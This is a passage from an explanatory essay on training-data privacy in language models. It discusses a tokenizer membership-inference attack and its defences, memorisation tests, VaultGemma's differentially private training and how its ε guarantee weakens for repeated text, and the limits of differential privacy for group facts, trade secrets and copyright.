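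*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) presents an attack that infers whether a website supplied training text. The attack measures how much of the site's text consists of rare tokens, then compares the result with the same measurement from tokenizers the researchers trained without that site. In a test on 4,133 websites, half of which had supplied training text, the attack had an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is random guessing) for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. The best attack by Tong and colleagues scored 0.771.

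The new attack detected 37% of the used sites when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the unused ones. In this test, about 97% of the flagged sites would be in the training data. If only one in 100 candidate sites had been used, that figure would fall to 27%. Tong and colleagues also find that larger datasets are usually easier to detect, so a small personal blog is probably at less risk than a large forum.

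Jain and colleagues then tried to defend the tokenizer. The middle column shows the first result for each defence, and the last column shows the result when an attacker knows about the defence and adapts to it.

| Defence | Initial AUC | AUC after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tokens typical of the training sites | 0.548 | 0.694 |
| Remove tokens with fewer than 64 occurrences | 0.609 | 0.761 |
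| Randomise the order of merges | – | about 0.71 |
| Cap each site's contribution | 0.523 with 12,000 tokens | 0.725 with 200,000 tokens |

Removing a rare token also leaves a trace, because the site's text then breaks into unusual fragments. The cap fails at a realistic vocabulary size, and a cap without noise provides no formal guarantee. Jain and colleagues did not test differentially private training, in which the developer adds noise to the counts while building the vocabulary. All these results assume that the attacker knows how the developer built the tokenizer and has similar text to train other tokenizers on.

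### What can the model itself repeat?

A model can leak more than a word list can, because it may reproduce passages from its training text. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma models for this on about a million samples of training text. They gave each model 50 tokens from a document and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with changes to at most 10%. All the ordinary Gemma models reproduced some passages, though newer versions did so less often.

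Copies, even inexact ones, make this more likely. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a finding by Shilov and colleagues that a near-copy adds 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. By that measure, 30 lightly edited copies of the article about Ana would have about the same effect as 24 identical ones.

It is much harder to detect whether a model was trained on an ordinary document. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which many tests for this did little better than chance. The risk from the model is therefore probably greatest for text that appears many times.

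### VaultGemma

To limit leaks from the model itself, Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier Gemma model. At each of 100,000 steps, the software took about 518,000 passages and calculated how each would change the model. It capped the size of each change, added Gaussian noise to the total and used the result to update the model. When Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation, they detected no reproduced passages.

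The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in 10 billion. Google fills these sequences by joining short documents and splitting long ones, so a sequence may contain several people's text or only part of one person's. Google treats repeated sequences as separate units, and its training mix can include the same document up to seven times. Under the group rule, the guarantee weakens quickly for text that appears in several sequences.

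| Sequences with the same information | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 9 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 140 million |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 13 | 26 | over 1 |

A δ above 1 guarantees nothing. A single document of roughly 10,000 words fills 13 sequences, and a short document that appears seven times can also reach 13 if most of its copies cross a boundary between two sequences. A calculation for Gaussian noise would give a better bound than this simple rule, and the real leak may be tiny, as the memorisation test suggests. But the published ε of 2 doesn't cover everything about a person, or even all copies of one page.

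Privacy also came at a high cost in quality.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues report that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. The performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is probably larger than the loss caused by private training alone, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe.

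VaultGemma also shares its tokenizer with other Google models. Google built that tokenizer without differential privacy, so the guarantee of ε = 2 doesn't cover the vocabulary.

### Is noise pointless if the model can leak?

Few developers accept such a loss of quality, so most models have no finite ε. The total privacy loss from the model and a published count of its training documents then has no limit, however much noise the developer adds to the count. Adding that noise may seem pointless when anyone can query a model trained on the documents themselves.

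Near and Darais reply that an unprotected release doesn't weaken the guarantee of a protected one. Suppose an attacker questions the model and becomes 70% sure that Ana has a diagnosis. A noisy count at ε = 0.1 can raise this to at most 72%, because ε limits how much the odds can change, whatever they were before. An exact count could make the attacker certain. The noise therefore still limits what the count reveals about Ana, as long as the developer draws the noise independently of the model.

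The reply is convincing for facts the model doesn't reveal and data it never saw, such as patient records a developer used only for testing. It is less convincing when the model already recites the article about Ana. Noise can't make that article secret again, and Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data would cancel the guarantee completely. A developer in this position should fix the larger leak first, and shouldn't present the ε of a count as a measure of the whole corpus's privacy.

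### Group facts, trade secrets and copyright

Some harms would remain even if everything released from the corpus had a small ε. Suppose a published statistic shows that 70% of contributors who worked at a certain factory have a lung disease. An insurer could raise Ana's premium because she worked there, even if she never contributed to the corpus. Near and Darais explain that differential privacy covers only harms that depend on a person's own data. Statistics are usually published to share facts about groups, so noise strong enough to hide those facts would make the figures useless.

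The guarantee also doesn't determine who should receive an answer. Sadia and colleagues give the example of a hospital that may share a statistic about HIV patients with an approved researcher but not with a budget analyst. Adding noise doesn't make the analyst an appropriate recipient, so their system can also apply access rules.

Differential privacy also does not protect a company's trade secrets. Hayase and colleagues describe the training data of leading models as a trade secret, and a competitor might want to know what share of it is code. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, noise at ε = 0.1 per document would typically change the published share by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The competitor would learn the share almost exactly, so noise would not resolve xAI's complaint about the Californian law.

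Copyright holdings raise a similar problem. If a publisher has 2 million articles in the corpus, an ε of 0.1 per article becomes 200,000 for the publisher under the group rule. The developer could instead make each publisher the unit, but at the same ε this would require noise with an average size of 20 million documents. That would change a total of 10 billion by only about 0.2%, but it would hide whether the developer had used the publisher's articles at all, which is what a copyright holder wants to find out.
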